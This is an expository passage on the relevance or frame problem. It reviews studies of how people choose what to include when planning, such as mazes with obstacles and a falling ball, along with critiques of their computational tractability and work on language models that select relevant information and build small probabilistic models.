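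In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Mark Ho points out that the participants kept thinking and had the knowledge they needed. They tried other ideas, such as sticking the candle to the wall with melted wax, and readily accepted the solution when they heard it. More thinking does not help if someone's model of the problem leaves out the fact they need.

In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) explain fixedness by the effort of including details and the effort of switching between ways of simplifying a task. A pedestrian normally treats a building as a solid obstacle, which saves the effort of considering the corridors inside. Once this has become a habit, the pedestrian may continue to ignore the corridors even when one would be a useful shortcut.

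They tested this with mazes made of notched blocks. The notches were useless in the early mazes but provided shortcuts in some later ones. Across two studies, with 377 and 294 adults, people tended to ignore the notches at first and to keep ignoring them when they would have helped.

A small calculation shows how a penalty for switching can produce this behaviour. Suppose each step loses one point, and the route around the blocks takes 14 steps while the route through a notch takes 10. Thinking about notches loses 2 points per maze, and starting to think about them loses another 3 once. For a single maze, ignoring the notches scores −14 and switching scores −10 − 2 − 3 = −15, so the longer route is better. Over two such mazes, ignoring the notches scores −28 and switching scores −15 − 12 = −27. Continuing to ignore the notches can therefore be sensible on the last maze but a mistake when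 more remain.

People's persistence is weak evidence for this account, because a large enough penalty for switching could explain almost any case of it. One model with penalties for both detail and switching accounted for people's good choices, mistakes and reaction times, which is stronger evidence. The model still leaves a practical difficulty, because a person has to consider the notches at least briefly to discover that they would save four steps, and a habit of ignoring them makes that less likely.

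### Working out what someone ignored

If a construal affects what people do, an observer may be able to infer it from their actions. Suppose someone in the three-obstacle maze sets off on the eight-step detour and walks into B. A plausible explanation is that they planned around A and left B out. An observer who assumes that they considered everything might instead conclude, less plausibly, that they wanted to reach B or moved at random. An observer can't tell whether they included C, because the plan would have been the same either way.

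Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, turned this reasoning into a method. They add a bias to the value of each construal, such as a tendency to ignore ice on the road. The probability of a driver's behaviour is then

P(behaviour | biases) = Σ<sub>C</sub> P(behaviour | C) × P(C | biases)

where the sum covers every construal C that the driver might have chosen at the start. The method looks for the biases that make the observed behaviour most likely.

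In their simplified driving game, the driver gains 100 points for reaching the goal, and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. A car on ice has a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways. Suppose a bias lowers the value of a construal by 10 for each patch of ice it includes, on top of the usual reduction of 1. The driver is then likely to include a patch only if ignoring it would lose more than about 11 points on average. In one example, a driver with this bias drove over one patch but avoided another. With a bias ten times as strong, the driver crossed both and risked hitting parked cars.

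Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring what people want from what they do, usually assumes that they have an accurate model of the whole task. It could therefore infer that a driver who overlooks ice likes driving on it. Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 journeys by a driver who tended to ignore ice, then gave the method the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. The reconstructed driver behaved more erratically than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also mostly used only one of two icy patches that the original had used about equally, so the bonus could not reproduce the effects of ignoring ice.

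In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, the new method recovered their tendencies to notice or ignore ice and cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars. A crash is so serious that most drivers will attend to parked cars whatever their bias, which makes that bias hard to infer from their behaviour.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested their method on 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, and could estimate a driver's biases from about 12 minutes of driving. But they generated the driving with the same kind of model they used to interpret it, so the test shows that the method can recover biases when its assumptions are true. Each simulated driver kept one construal throughout, while human drivers may change what they attend to during a journey. People may also have biases that the researchers did not list, or goals that the observer does not know.

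*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) studies how to infer a player's preferences between goals in a version of the notched mazes. A simulated player who does not understand notches prefers a pink goal to a yellow one, but reaches the pink goal in only one of three demonstrations because the other routes to it pass through notches. A model that infers only preferences wrongly assigns high probability to the player preferring yellow, while a model that also infers the player's construal correctly identifies the preference for pink. In the paper's experiments, people interpreting others' paths also considered what those others understood about the maze.

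### Effects that someone has already listed

All these studies begin with a list of things that an agent could include. For the original mazes, Ho and colleagues supplied one effect for pressing a key, one for the central wall and one for each obstacle. The players could see every obstacle and knew what obstacles do. The researchers chose this design so that they could study how people select information separately from how they discover it. Neither the theory nor a search through a causal network can find an effect that nobody has listed, such as the woman's burst pipe.

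How someone divides a task into effects also changes the value of each construal. If the agent could represent A and B as one barrier, it would find the same ten-step route with one effect instead of two, and the best value would rise from −12 to −11. The penalty for a construal's complexity therefore depends on the vocabulary used to describe the task, and Fodor's fridgeon example showed that choosing a vocabulary is a problem in its own right. The players in the notched mazes could choose between two ways of describing the blocks, but the experimenters had designed the mazes to make both available.

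Value-guided construal is also a standard for judging a choice of model, but Ho and colleagues left open how people find or learn good construals. To calculate their main predictions, they made a plan for each of the 128 subsets of seven obstacles, and they warned against taking this as a description of what happens in the mind. One subset contains all seven obstacles, so an agent that followed the same procedure would have to plan with the full model before it could decide what to leave out.

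## Building a partial model without first consulting the full one

An agent uses a partial model to avoid thinking about everything, but it needs the full model to find out exactly how good the partial one is. To score even an empty construal by its value in the real task, the agent must account for the obstacles the construal leaves out. Chen and colleagues point out that searching for the best construal this way takes more computation than planning with every object.

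An agent that includes all seven obstacles in one of the original mazes has to make only one plan, but Ho and colleagues needed 128 to find the best construal, one for each possible subset of the obstacles. Twenty obstacles would require 1,048,576. The calculation is even larger if the agent can revise its construal along the way. When Ho and colleagues fitted that version to people's answers, they saved time by limiting construals to three obstacles. Icard and Goodman's measure has the same difficulty.

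The difficulty is smaller if the agent only needs a plan that works, because checking a plan usually takes less computation than finding one. An agent can check a ten-step route through a maze by looking at ten squares, but it may have to explore most of the maze to find that route. It could therefore plan with a few obstacles and use the full map only to check the result. But the check doesn't show whether a shorter route exists or which obstacles the agent should have considered.

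### Why the best selection can be intractable

A cleverer method might find the best construal without trying every subset, but probably not in every task. Suppose an agent has a list of all the blocked routes that are shorter than the best open one. Its construal must include at least one obstacle from each of these routes, or the agent will plan to take one of them. Finding the smallest such set of obstacles is easy for two routes, but for long lists in which one obstacle can block many routes, it is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

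Critics of resource-rational theories object more generally that taking the cost of thinking into account makes an agent's problem harder. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) quotes Gigerenzer and two co-authors, who wrote that optimization "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". A resource-rational agent must find the best combination of an action and a way of choosing it, whereas an agent that ignores the cost of thinking must find only the best action.

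Ho and colleagues give the usual reply, that the optimum is a standard for judging what people do, not a procedure they follow. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford had earlier defended rational theories of the mind by comparing people to birds, which can fly without knowing aerodynamics.

van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, argue that this reply does not remove the difficulty. If people's choices match the optimum, something in their heads must produce those choices, whether or not it resembles the theorist's calculations. If the problem is NP-hard, then on the usual assumption no process can solve every case quickly. This applies to unconscious processes and networks of neurons as much as to explicit reasoning.

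If evolution or learning had worked out the answers in advance, a person in a familiar situation would only have to retrieve one, but people also face an endless variety of new situations. A rule of thumb can be fast in new situations too, but a fast rule must differ from the optimum in infinitely many cases, so a theory that people reach the optimum would be wrong about those cases. Finding even an approximate answer is often intractable.

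One solution is to restrict the theory to the situations people normally face. A problem that is intractable in general may be easy in the cases that usually come up, just as a bird can fly in ordinary weather but not in a violent enough storm. A theorist should therefore state which restrictions make the problem tractable. In a maze, for example, there might be few obstacles, or most of the tempting routes might have only one.

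The reply about standards is correct but incomplete. We can say that A and B form the best construal of the three-obstacle maze without saying how anyone would find it. But Ho and colleagues also found that people's attention resembles the optimum, at least in small mazes, and a standard cannot explain how people come close to it.

### Leaving the work to evolution

Lieder and Griffiths leave the choice of a good procedure mostly to evolution, development and learning, and accept that these processes have limits too. Rich and colleagues asked how hard this choice would be for evolution. Their version of the problem includes a list of situations, a score for each action in each situation and a limit on the resources used for thinking. The task is to find a mind that stays within the limit and achieves at least a certain average score.

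They proved that designing a resource-rational mind is NP-hard, and so is designing one made of simple heuristics or of modules. This holds even when the required score is very low, so settling for "good enough" does not avoid it. The proof shows that a fast method for designing such minds would provide a fast method for a problem already known to be NP-hard. They illustrate this kind of proof with a parent who can easily turn any scheduling problem into a map for a child to colour with three crayons, so that no neighbouring areas match. The finished map would give the parent a schedule. Since scheduling is hard, colouring maps must be hard too.

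The same problem is easy for a mind that maximizes expected utility and has no limit on thinking. Evolution would only have to produce a short program that tries every action and picks the best, though the program would take far too long to run.

Evolution searches by random mutation and selection, and Rich and colleagues argue that random search has the same limits as other computation. But their result applies to methods that must succeed for every possible list of situations, while evolution had to deal with only one world and often failed. The result therefore doesn't rule out that evolution produced good ways of selecting what to think about, but it does show that anyone who appeals to evolution needs to explain what made the search feasible. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly", in that it tends to present tasks that can be solved, and they admit that this is not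 yet an explanation.

### Learning what is worth including

Some programs learn from experience which objects to consider. A household robot may know about thousands of objects but need only the potatoes, a pot and a fork to boil potatoes. Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances*, trained a neural network to predict which objects a planning program would need. The network scores each object between 0 and 1 based on the current situation and the goal, and the planner uses only the objects that score above a threshold.

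In one example, a robot has to stack block B on block D, but block A is on top of B. Block C is irrelevant, and the network gives it a score of 0.03. The program first plans with only the blocks that score above 0.95, which are B and D, and the plan fails because it ignores A. The program then lowers the threshold to about 0.9, which adds A, and the next plan works. If every plan failed, the threshold would eventually fall low enough to include every block, so a bad prediction only delays the solution to a solvable problem.

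The program still has to consult full models, but it does so in advance. To produce examples for the network, it starts with all the objects in a training problem and removes them one at a time. It leaves an object out if the planner can still find a plan that works without it, and otherwise puts it back. This involves planning many times with nearly every object included, which is practical because the training problems are small. The network needed fewer than 50 training problems, and could then handle problems with hundreds or thousands of objects. Planning with the network's selections was much faster than the alternatives Silver and colleagues tested.

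This method can handle some objects that matter only in combination. A program that started with everything in the three-obstacle maze would keep both A and B, because removing either makes the plan fail. But removing objects one at a time can fail. Silver and colleagues imagine ten widgets, an action that destroys a widget, and the goal of having a number of widgets divisible by ten. A planner given only nine widgets would destroy all nine, leaving one, so the program would keep all ten. Yet it needs none of them, because the goal is already met without any action.

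Scoring objects separately also causes trouble when a task needs a certain number of identical things. If a recipe needs three eggs and there are a dozen, every egg gets the same score, so the planner gets either all twelve or none.

The main limit is that new problems can contain different objects and goals, but must have the same properties, actions and effects as the training problems. A network trained on stacking can learn that whatever is on top of a block matters, but its training would give it no basis for predicting that drying time matters in a task with wet glue. The program could still recover by lowering the threshold, but it might add hundreds of useless objects first. It also needs the designer's complete model to check each plan, so it could not discover an effect of glue that the designer had left out.

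### Adding obstacles as the plan meets them

Chen and colleagues propose a "just-in-time" model that needs no training on similar tasks and never scores a construal. The agent builds its construal while imagining what will happen:

1. It starts with almost nothing. In the mazes, it includes only its own position, the goal and the central cross that is in every maze.
2. It plans a route using what it has included so far and imagines taking a step.
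3. It looks at the square it would enter next.
4. If an obstacle is there, it adds the obstacle and plans a new route from where it has got to.
5. It may forget obstacles it has not needed for a while.

It repeats this process until its imagined route reaches the goal. The search is partly random, so the agent may imagine a different route each time, but it prefers to continue in a straight line when routes seem equally good.

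In the three-obstacle maze, A blocks the six-step direct route, B blocks the eight-step detour, and the ten-step detour is open. Suppose all three routes separate at the start, the agent would meet A after two steps of the direct route, and it would meet B after three steps of the eight-step detour. If it always plans the shortest route it believes to be open and forgets nothing, it proceeds like this:

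| Obstacles included | Route imagined | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Direct | A, after 2 steps |
| A | Back to the start, then the 8-step detour | B, after 5 more steps |
| A and B | Back to the start, then the 10-step detour | The goal, after 13 more steps |

The agent makes three plans and ends with A and B, the best construal according to Ho and colleagues' theory. Scoring all eight subsets would have taken eight plans and eight evaluations. The agent never considers C, even to label it irrelevant, whereas Dennett's robot R2D1 could not ignore irrelevant things in this way. The agent also handles obstacles that matter only together, because it adds A when A gets in the way, without checking whether this improves the construal's score.

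The disadvantage is that the imagined route takes 20 steps instead of 10. An agent that did all this before moving could cut out the parts where it turned back, but the model replans from the point it has reached, so its route can be longer than necessary.

The just-in-time agent can also reach the goal without including any obstacles if its first search happens to choose the ten-step detour, although an empty construal has a value of only −100 in Ho and colleagues' theory. The agent's construal only has to support the route it is imagining, so it often includes fewer obstacles than the construal that is optimal under that theory.

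### What people looked at and remembered

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data from Ho and colleagues' experiments. They measured how closely each model's predictions followed people's behaviour, using the version of value-guided construal in which the agent can revise its construal. A correlation of 1 means that predictions and behaviour rise and fall exactly together, 0 means that they show no such relation, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. The just-in-time model had the higher correlation on all nine measures, including these three:

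| What people did | Just-in-time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled obstacles, special mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Revealed obstacles with the mouse, original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Revealed obstacles with the mouse, special mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The two models differ most on the mouse movements, but there players had to reveal an obstacle to find out whether it mattered, which favours a model of where people look while they plan over a theory of which obstacles are worth including. Memory is a better test of what people kept in mind, and the models made very similar predictions about memory and did almost equally well.

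The just-in-time model's search also has two adjustable weights, one for the distance travelled from the start and one for the estimated distance to the goal. Chen and colleagues fitted these separately to each of nine measures, and for six of them the best weight for the distance to the goal was negative. Under their formula, a negative weight makes the search favour squares further from the goal, which would be a strange way to plan. The close fit is therefore better evidence that people notice obstacles as they come across them than that they search for routes the way the model does.

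### A falling ball

To test the idea outside mazes, Chen and colleagues showed 220 people a ball suspended above a set of obstacles. They clicked ten times on the ground to show where they thought the ball would land. After a third of the trials, they saw the scene again with one obstacle shown both in its original position and slightly to the side, and had to say which position was correct. They did not know in advance which obstacle they would have to remember.

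In this version of the just-in-time model, the agent imagines the ball falling and adds any obstacle that comes close to its path. The simulation is slightly random, because people can't predict exactly how a ball will bounce. Value-guided construal includes obstacles according to how much they improve the prediction, measured against a simulation that contains every obstacle. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated with what people remembered at 0.87, compared with 0.82 for value-guided construal. Again, the two models mostly made the same predictions about which obstacles people would remember.

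Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second study, with 50 people, in which the two models made opposite predictions. They divided the ground into five sections and asked participants which one the ball would land in. Some scenes contained an obstacle that the ball was certain to hit but that barely affected which section it landed in. Others contained an obstacle that the ball would hit only about half the time but that would change the section if it did. The just-in-time model predicts better memory for the first kind of obstacle, because it turns up in nearly every simulation, whereas value-guided construal predicts better memory for the second, because including it improves the answer.

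People remembered the first kind better. The just-in-time model's correlation with their memory was 0.84, while value-guided construal's was −0.65. Chen and colleagues had kept the just-in-time model's settings from the first study rather than adjusting them to fit the new results.

This is the strongest evidence for the model. It also fits the selection paradox, since a person cannot know that a bounce makes no difference without working out where the ball goes afterwards. But the participants were predicting an event and had no route to choose. The study shows that people do not select the best set of obstacles when they imagine a falling ball, but it did not test how close they come to that set when they plan.

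A control study with 100 people tested whether people might have remembered these obstacles just because they looked at them. Some obstacles were solid, and the ball passed through others as if they were painted on the wall. People remembered the solid ones better, though the difference was clear only for obstacles that the ball would meet early in its fall.

Another 100 people saw scenes with a teleporter, which moved the ball from an entrance to an exit elsewhere. Chen and colleagues could change the ball's path by swapping the entrance and exit, which left the scene looking almost the same. People chose the correct position 69 per cent of the time for obstacles the ball would hit, but did no better than chance for obstacles it would miss. The scene's appearance alone therefore cannot easily explain what they remembered.

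### When the method saves work

Chen and colleagues also compared four ways of planning in 40 computer-generated mazes. Each maze was ten squares by ten, with five to ten obstacles and at least one open route. The methods were just-in-time planning, planning with everything, planning with a random construal and a version of value-guided construal. The score for each was

−(length of the route) − α × (positions examined in the search) − β × (obstacles included)

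where α is the penalty for computation and β is the penalty for keeping an obstacle in mind.

Just-in-time planning had the best score for most values of α and β. Value-guided construal scored best only when there was no penalty for computation and a low penalty for including obstacles, because finding the best construal takes so much computation. Planning that includes everything scored best when the penalty for computation was high and the penalty for including obstacles was low, because it searches only once, while the just-in-time agent has to search again each time it meets an obstacle.

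This depends on the number of irrelevant obstacles, as the three-obstacle maze shows. Suppose every search examines 20 positions and α is 0.1. The just-in-time agent makes three searches and takes 20 steps, so it scores −26 − 2β. An agent that includes all three obstacles makes one search and takes 10 steps, so it scores −12 − 3β, which is better when β is less than 14. With seven more obstacles like C, the second agent would score −12 − 10β and the just-in-time agent's score would not change, so the just-in-time agent would do better whenever β was greater than 1.75. The method is most useful when most of what an agent could include is irrelevant, which is also when the relevance problem is most serious.

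### Nearby causes, a visible scene and a known target

Looking one step ahead works in these tasks because only nearby obstacles can affect the player or the ball. If a switch on the far side of the maze closed a gate, the agent would not find the switch by looking at the next square. The scene also stays in view and does not change, so the agent can leave obstacles out of its model and look them up when needed. And the instructions tell people which object to follow. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications, and note that in other experiments people failed to notice relevant moving objects unless someone pointed them out.

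The model is also better at finding obstacles than opportunities. Silver and colleagues observe that a planner produces a plan that fails if it leaves out an obstacle, but may find no plan at all if it leaves out the key to a locked door. The just-in-time agent adds an object to its construal when the object blocks the imagined route. A key on a shelf blocks nothing, so the agent could walk past it, add the locked door to its construal and take a long detour.

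Even the check for obstacles depends on the designer having already chosen what to check for. In the maze, the agent checks only whether something occupies the next square. Dennett's first robot would need a different check, such as imagining pulling the wagon and seeing what else would move. It would find the bomb, but it might also find dust, screws and a label. To add the bomb and ignore the rest, it would need to know that only the bomb threatens the battery.

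### Looking ahead in memory

Chen and colleagues suggest that the same approach could apply to imagined scenes and memory searches. They also expect people in familiar places to combine it with what they have learned. For example, someone planning a route through their home town might begin with a few useful landmarks and add details as they imagine the journey.

This could help with planning far ahead, such as packing a raincoat in a dry bedroom, which Dreyfus's account had difficulty explaining. A traveller who imagines walking from the train to the hotel may picture rain and think of the coat, even though nothing in the bedroom prompts the thought. But this works only if the traveller's memory puts rain into the scene, and the traveller can't check the imagined scene against the real street.

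Memory also has no obvious equivalent of the next square. In a maze, only an obstacle on that square can block the next step, so looking there is enough. In memory, the nearest equivalent is probably an associated idea, but the fact that matters may not be among the first associations. The woman with the wet lawn could ask where the water came from, which might lead her to pipes and then to the roadworks. But each question has many possible answers, and she has no map that shows the right one.

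The agent in the maze learns that it has left something out when its route runs into an obstacle it can see. But a plan that omits a remembered fact may run smoothly in the imagination. A cook planning osso buco for Granny might picture the butcher's counter and remember her remark about the quality of veal. If the cook pictures only the finished meal, nothing in the imagined dinner will go wrong.

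## Language models as a means of finding what is relevant

Someone who wonders why a lawn is wet has to think of pipes without going through everything they know. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned many connections of this kind from text. If you ask one why a lawn is wet after a dry night, it will probably mention a leaking pipe, although nobody gave it a list of the causes of wet grass. Icard and Goodman's agent, by contrast, chooses among variables already in its network, and the players in Ho and colleagues' mazes choose among obstacles they can see. A program that could come up with the options itself would do part of what these theories leave out.

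### How attention works

A language model is an artificial neural network that predicts text. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how probable each token is to come next. During training, it makes these predictions on text that often totals trillions of words, and a program slightly adjusts the numbers on the network's internal connections to improve the predictions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and can hold a conversation.

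To predict the next word well, the network has to use the relevant earlier words, even when they are far back in the text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how it does this through a mechanism called attention. Each token starts as a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The network revises these numbers in a series of layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens, and more from those that are more relevant to it. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can connect "it" with "class".

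The network calculates a score for each pair of tokens, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 by raising the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose that for "it", "class" scores 3, "student" scores 1 and "chose" scores 0, and ignore the other words. The results are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so "it" takes 84 per cent of its new information from "class", 11 per cent from "student" and 4 per cent from "chose". The scores come from numbers that the network learned in training, not from a rule about pronouns. Each layer makes several such calculations in parallel, and different ones can follow different relations, such as which verb goes with which subject.

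The designers did not take this mechanism from psychology, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the name "attention" potentially misleading. A person who attends to one thing usually fails to notice others, whereas the network gives every token some weight, however small. In this respect it resembles Dennett's third robot, which examined every implication before ignoring it. The robot ran out of time because it had to make a deduction for each implication, but the network only does a short calculation for each pair of tokens.

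That makes it practical to use everything in the input, as long as the input isn't too long. In a network that writes text, each token draws on itself and the tokens before it, so 1,000 tokens form about half a million pairs and 100,000 tokens form about five billion. The number of pairs grows quickly, but far more slowly than the number of possible selections, which is already about 10<sup>301</sup> for 1,000 tokens. The network may also be able to use facts that matter only in combination, because its layers build on one another. In the story of the frozen bomb, one layer could combine the bomb with the wagon, and a later one could combine the result with the temperature outside. A trained network isn't guaranteed to do this, but it could do so without checking every subset.

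The network also uses what it learned in training, which is stored in its connections rather than in the input. A standard network with 70 billion adjustable numbers uses nearly all of them for every token it writes, rather than searching through its knowledge fact by fact. This takes about two arithmetic operations per number, or roughly 140 billion per token, whatever the question is about.

A language model cannot weigh a fact that is in neither its training data nor its input. One such fact might be that workmen dug up a woman's road the day before she found her lawn wet. If she asks only why her lawn is wet, the model may suggest a leaking pipe, which may remind her of the workmen. If she mentions the workmen in her question, she has already picked them out of everything that happened that day. She could avoid choosing by giving the model her whole diary, provided that the diary fits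 in the input and mentions the roadworks.

Long tasks raise the same difficulty repeatedly. Developers build agents by connecting language models to databases, tools and stores of notes. Once a task has produced more notes than the model's input can hold, something has to select which ones to bring back. A search program can do this quickly, but it needs search terms, which still leaves unexplained how an agent working on a problem about grass would choose to search for "road".

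### A model written for one question

A language model can also supply the variables for a different kind of reasoning. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggest that people who face a new question build a small model for that question alone and reason with it. They call a system that works this way a model synthesis architecture. They point out that both Icard and Goodman, and Ho and colleagues, showed that small models can stand in for large ones, but said relatively little about how a mind arrives at the small ones.

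In their version, the language model Llama-3.1-70B writes the small model as a probabilistic program, which is a program that makes random choices. Each run produces one way events might have gone. To draw a conclusion, the computer runs the program many times, keeps the runs that agree with the evidence and counts how often each answer occurs in them.

One of their examples is a tug-of-war tournament. The description tells the reader that the result of a match depends on how hard the athletes pull, and that this depends on their strength and other factors, including effort. Kay beat Avery in the first match. A volunteer then added, in the style of a sports commentator, that Kay had pulled a shoulder muscle while winning and could not pull as hard afterwards. The questions ask how strong the athletes are, how much effort they made and who would win a new match. The system goes through five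 stages:

1. **Parsing.** The language model translates each observation and question into code. The sentence about Kay becomes a condition that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in match 1 and beat Avery in match 1. The code uses terms such as "pulled muscle in shoulder" before anything has defined them.
2. **Retrieving background knowledge.** The language model writes a description of what else matters. In this case it wrote that such injuries are rare, that they affect later matches, that stronger athletes probably try harder, and that an athlete's pull depends on strength, effort and earlier injuries.
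3. **Drawing a graph.** Along with the description, it lists which variables depend on which. A team's pull depends on its members' pulls, for instance, and the winner depends on the teams' pulls. The system produces eight versions of the description and graph, and the language model scores them and keeps the best.
4. **Writing the program.** The language model turns the description into code. It gave each athlete a 5 per cent chance of pulling a shoulder muscle in any match and reduced an injured athlete's pull to 70 per cent. The system accepts the program if it runs and returns answers.
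5. **Inference.** The computer runs the program and discards every run that contradicts the evidence, until it has kept 500.

The last stage is the slowest. If Kay and Avery are equally likely to win and Kay is injured in only one match in twenty, about one run in forty fits the evidence, so the computer needs about 20,000 runs to keep 500.

Wong and colleagues do not print the answers for Kay, but a simplified version shows how they are related. It assumes that every strength from 0 to 100 is equally likely and that everyone always makes the same effort. Kay's expected strength is 50 before the match and about 67 after Kay beats Avery. The injury does not change this estimate, because it came too late to affect the win. Kay would be certain to win a rematch without the injury, but with it Kay wins only if 70 per cent of Kay's strength is still more than Avery's, which has a probability of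 0.7. So the injury should lower the forecast but not the estimate of Kay's strength. A reasoner that answered each question separately could easily get one right and the other wrong.

### The three experiments

Wong and colleagues compared the system with people in three experiments, which left more and more for the reasoner to fill in:

| | What the description contained | People who judged | Descriptions |
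|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | All the important variables and how they affect one another | 78 | 18 |
| Experiment 2 | The main variables, but not how they work | 80 | 18 |
| Experiment 3 | As in experiment 2, plus a new detail from a volunteer | 20 | 9 |

The supplement lists 76 participants for the first experiment. The sports were tug-of-war, canoe racing and, in the first two experiments, a biathlon of skiing and shooting. Each description came with eight questions. Three were about a lasting trait such as strength, three about something that varies between matches, such as effort, and two about the result of a new match. Participants gave five answers to each question so they could show how unsure they were.

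Wong and colleagues compared the system with two main baselines, both using the same Llama model without a program. One answered the questions directly, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. In the first two experiments, the researchers also wrote a program by hand for each sport.

The system's average answers generally rose and fell with people's, and its agreement with them was usually within the range of agreement between two halves of the participants. This is encouraging, but people's answers varied so much that the range was wide and not hard to fall within. The comparison with rival methods is more informative. Overall, the system matched people better than the language model did by itself. The advantage was greatest in the third experiment, and it was clearer for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, which had appeared in published experiments that Llama may have seen in training.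 For the biathlon, the system and its rivals did about equally well.

The language model's typical mistake was to give too much weight to a surprising result. In one canoeing example, an athlete called C kept losing to teams that included A, then beat A once. People still thought C was weaker than average, but both versions of the unaided language model rated C as particularly strong and predicted that C's team would beat A's in a new race. Both versions had all the relevant results in their input, so the error was in how they combined them. The program handled such cases better because it had to account for all the results together, and a single bad day explains one defeat more easily than it explains several.

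Wong and colleagues conclude that language models may be better at bringing up relevant knowledge than at combining it. Their evidence comes from a model released in 2024. They expected the leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to do better on their own and to write better programs when used inside the system. The size of the gap in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to its size in late 2026.

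The third experiment is the most interesting for the relevance problem, because nobody could have prepared for the details that volunteers supplied. One athlete had just had an energy drink, another was new to canoeing and a third had hardly slept. But the way Wong and colleagues chose these details made the test easier. Twenty volunteers wrote 81 comments, each meant to change the writer's own prediction of a match. Wong and colleagues dropped the volunteers whose predictions did not then move in the required direction. From the remaining comments, they picked nine that each concerned one athlete, leaving out general remarks such as that it was raining. Every detail in the test was therefore relevant. The system had to work out how each one mattered, but it never had to identify and ignore irrelevant details, such as the colour of an athlete's shoes.

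If a comment did mention the shoes, the system would translate it into code like any other observation. The graph could leave the shoes unconnected to anything else, so the answers need not change, but the computer would still have to find runs in which Kay's shoes were red. If one run in five had red shoes, it would need five times as many runs. The design keeps everything in the description, but it has no stage for discarding anything.

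### What the language model does unexplained

This architecture avoids the problem that made a literal search for the best construal unworkable, because it never compares the small model with a full one. It evaluates eight descriptions instead of every possible subset of a person's knowledge. Unlike value-guided construal or a backward search through a causal network, it can also introduce a variable that nobody listed, so its model could include the woman's burst pipe.

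Whether the small model includes what is relevant depends on the language model, which both proposes the descriptions and scores their relevance. Wong and colleagues give a general account of what makes a small model good, which weighs the accuracy of its answers against the computation it needs. But in their experiments, the relevance score came from a language model that had been shown some examples. If all eight descriptions leave out a burst pipe, no later stage will detect the omission, because the final check only tests whether the program runs, and a program that covers only sprinklers and rain can pass it.

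The examples in the instructions also partly determined what the system included in its programs. Its instructions for modeling tug-of-war contained finished programs for canoe racing and the biathlon, which have almost the same structure, with a lasting trait and a varying one together determining who wins. The system could often rearrange these parts for a new sport, but it had trouble when a description needed a part that the examples lacked. At first, many of its programs got injuries wrong because they could not represent how an event in one match affects later matches. After Wong and colleagues supplied an example of events ordered in time, the programs began to handle injuries before, during and after a match. As with Fodor's fridgeons, someone had to provide suitable terms before the selection could go well. Wong and colleagues think that larger language models, or ones trained specially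 for this work, may need less help.

The system's programs were also too similar to one another. People's answers changed between the detailed and brief descriptions, especially for canoe racing, but the system's hardly did. Given less information, people seem to have filled the gaps in different ways, while the language model kept filling them in the same way. Averaging people's judgements can hide this difference, so a good match with the average doesn't show that the system finds relevant facts the way any particular person does.

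### Testing for relevance directly

Oka (2025) used a more direct test in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. The language model plays a guide in a city where ten things are happening at once, including a car breakdown, children playing in a square, a building that could collapse at any moment, late trains and mimosa blooming in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to identify which information affects the route and which it can ignore, then recommend a route. The prompt then adds that the path near the café is closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards. The train trip makes the late trains relevant, though they didn't affect the walk to the library.

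Oka tested 12 models, one of them in two versions, five times each. ChatGPT-4o marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o itself 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The others were much smaller models that anyone can download. The best of them, Microsoft's Phi-3, averaged 28.0, and several scored 10 or less. Oka concludes that some language models may be acquiring the capacities needed to respond to the frame problem in a meaningful and stable way.

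The test supports the more modest conclusion that the larger models could write a sensible answer to this prompt. It was a small study by one author, with one scenario, no human participants for comparison and a marker that was also a candidate. Only one of the six marking criteria was about selecting relevant information. The rest covered things like consistency and clarity, so a model could get no marks for selection and still score 50. The scenario has no map, so it is unclear whether the unsafe building is near the route. Four of the entries gave exactly the same answer all five times, so their repeated trials added no information.

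A deeper limit is that the prompt lists ten facts and tells the model that some of them don't matter, whereas nobody had told Dennett's first robot to think about what else was on the wagon. A stricter test would describe a task without mentioning relevance, place the important fact among many pages of other material, and then change one detail elsewhere so that the fact stopped mattering. For example, the unsafe building might stand on the visitor's road in one version and across a river in the other. A model that avoids the building in both versions has learned that unsafe buildings are usually worth mentioning, but it hasn't worked out whether this one is in the way.

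Millière and Buckner recommend paired tests of this kind because a model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut. They describe earlier studies in which small changes to a familiar problem made language models fail. One study, from 2023, varied the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A network trained on many copies of the riddle might answer that the two weigh the same even when the question specifies two kilograms of feathers. It would then be relying on an irrelevant resemblance to the original and missing the number that matters. Critics took such failures as a sign that the networks match patterns from their training instead of reasoning.

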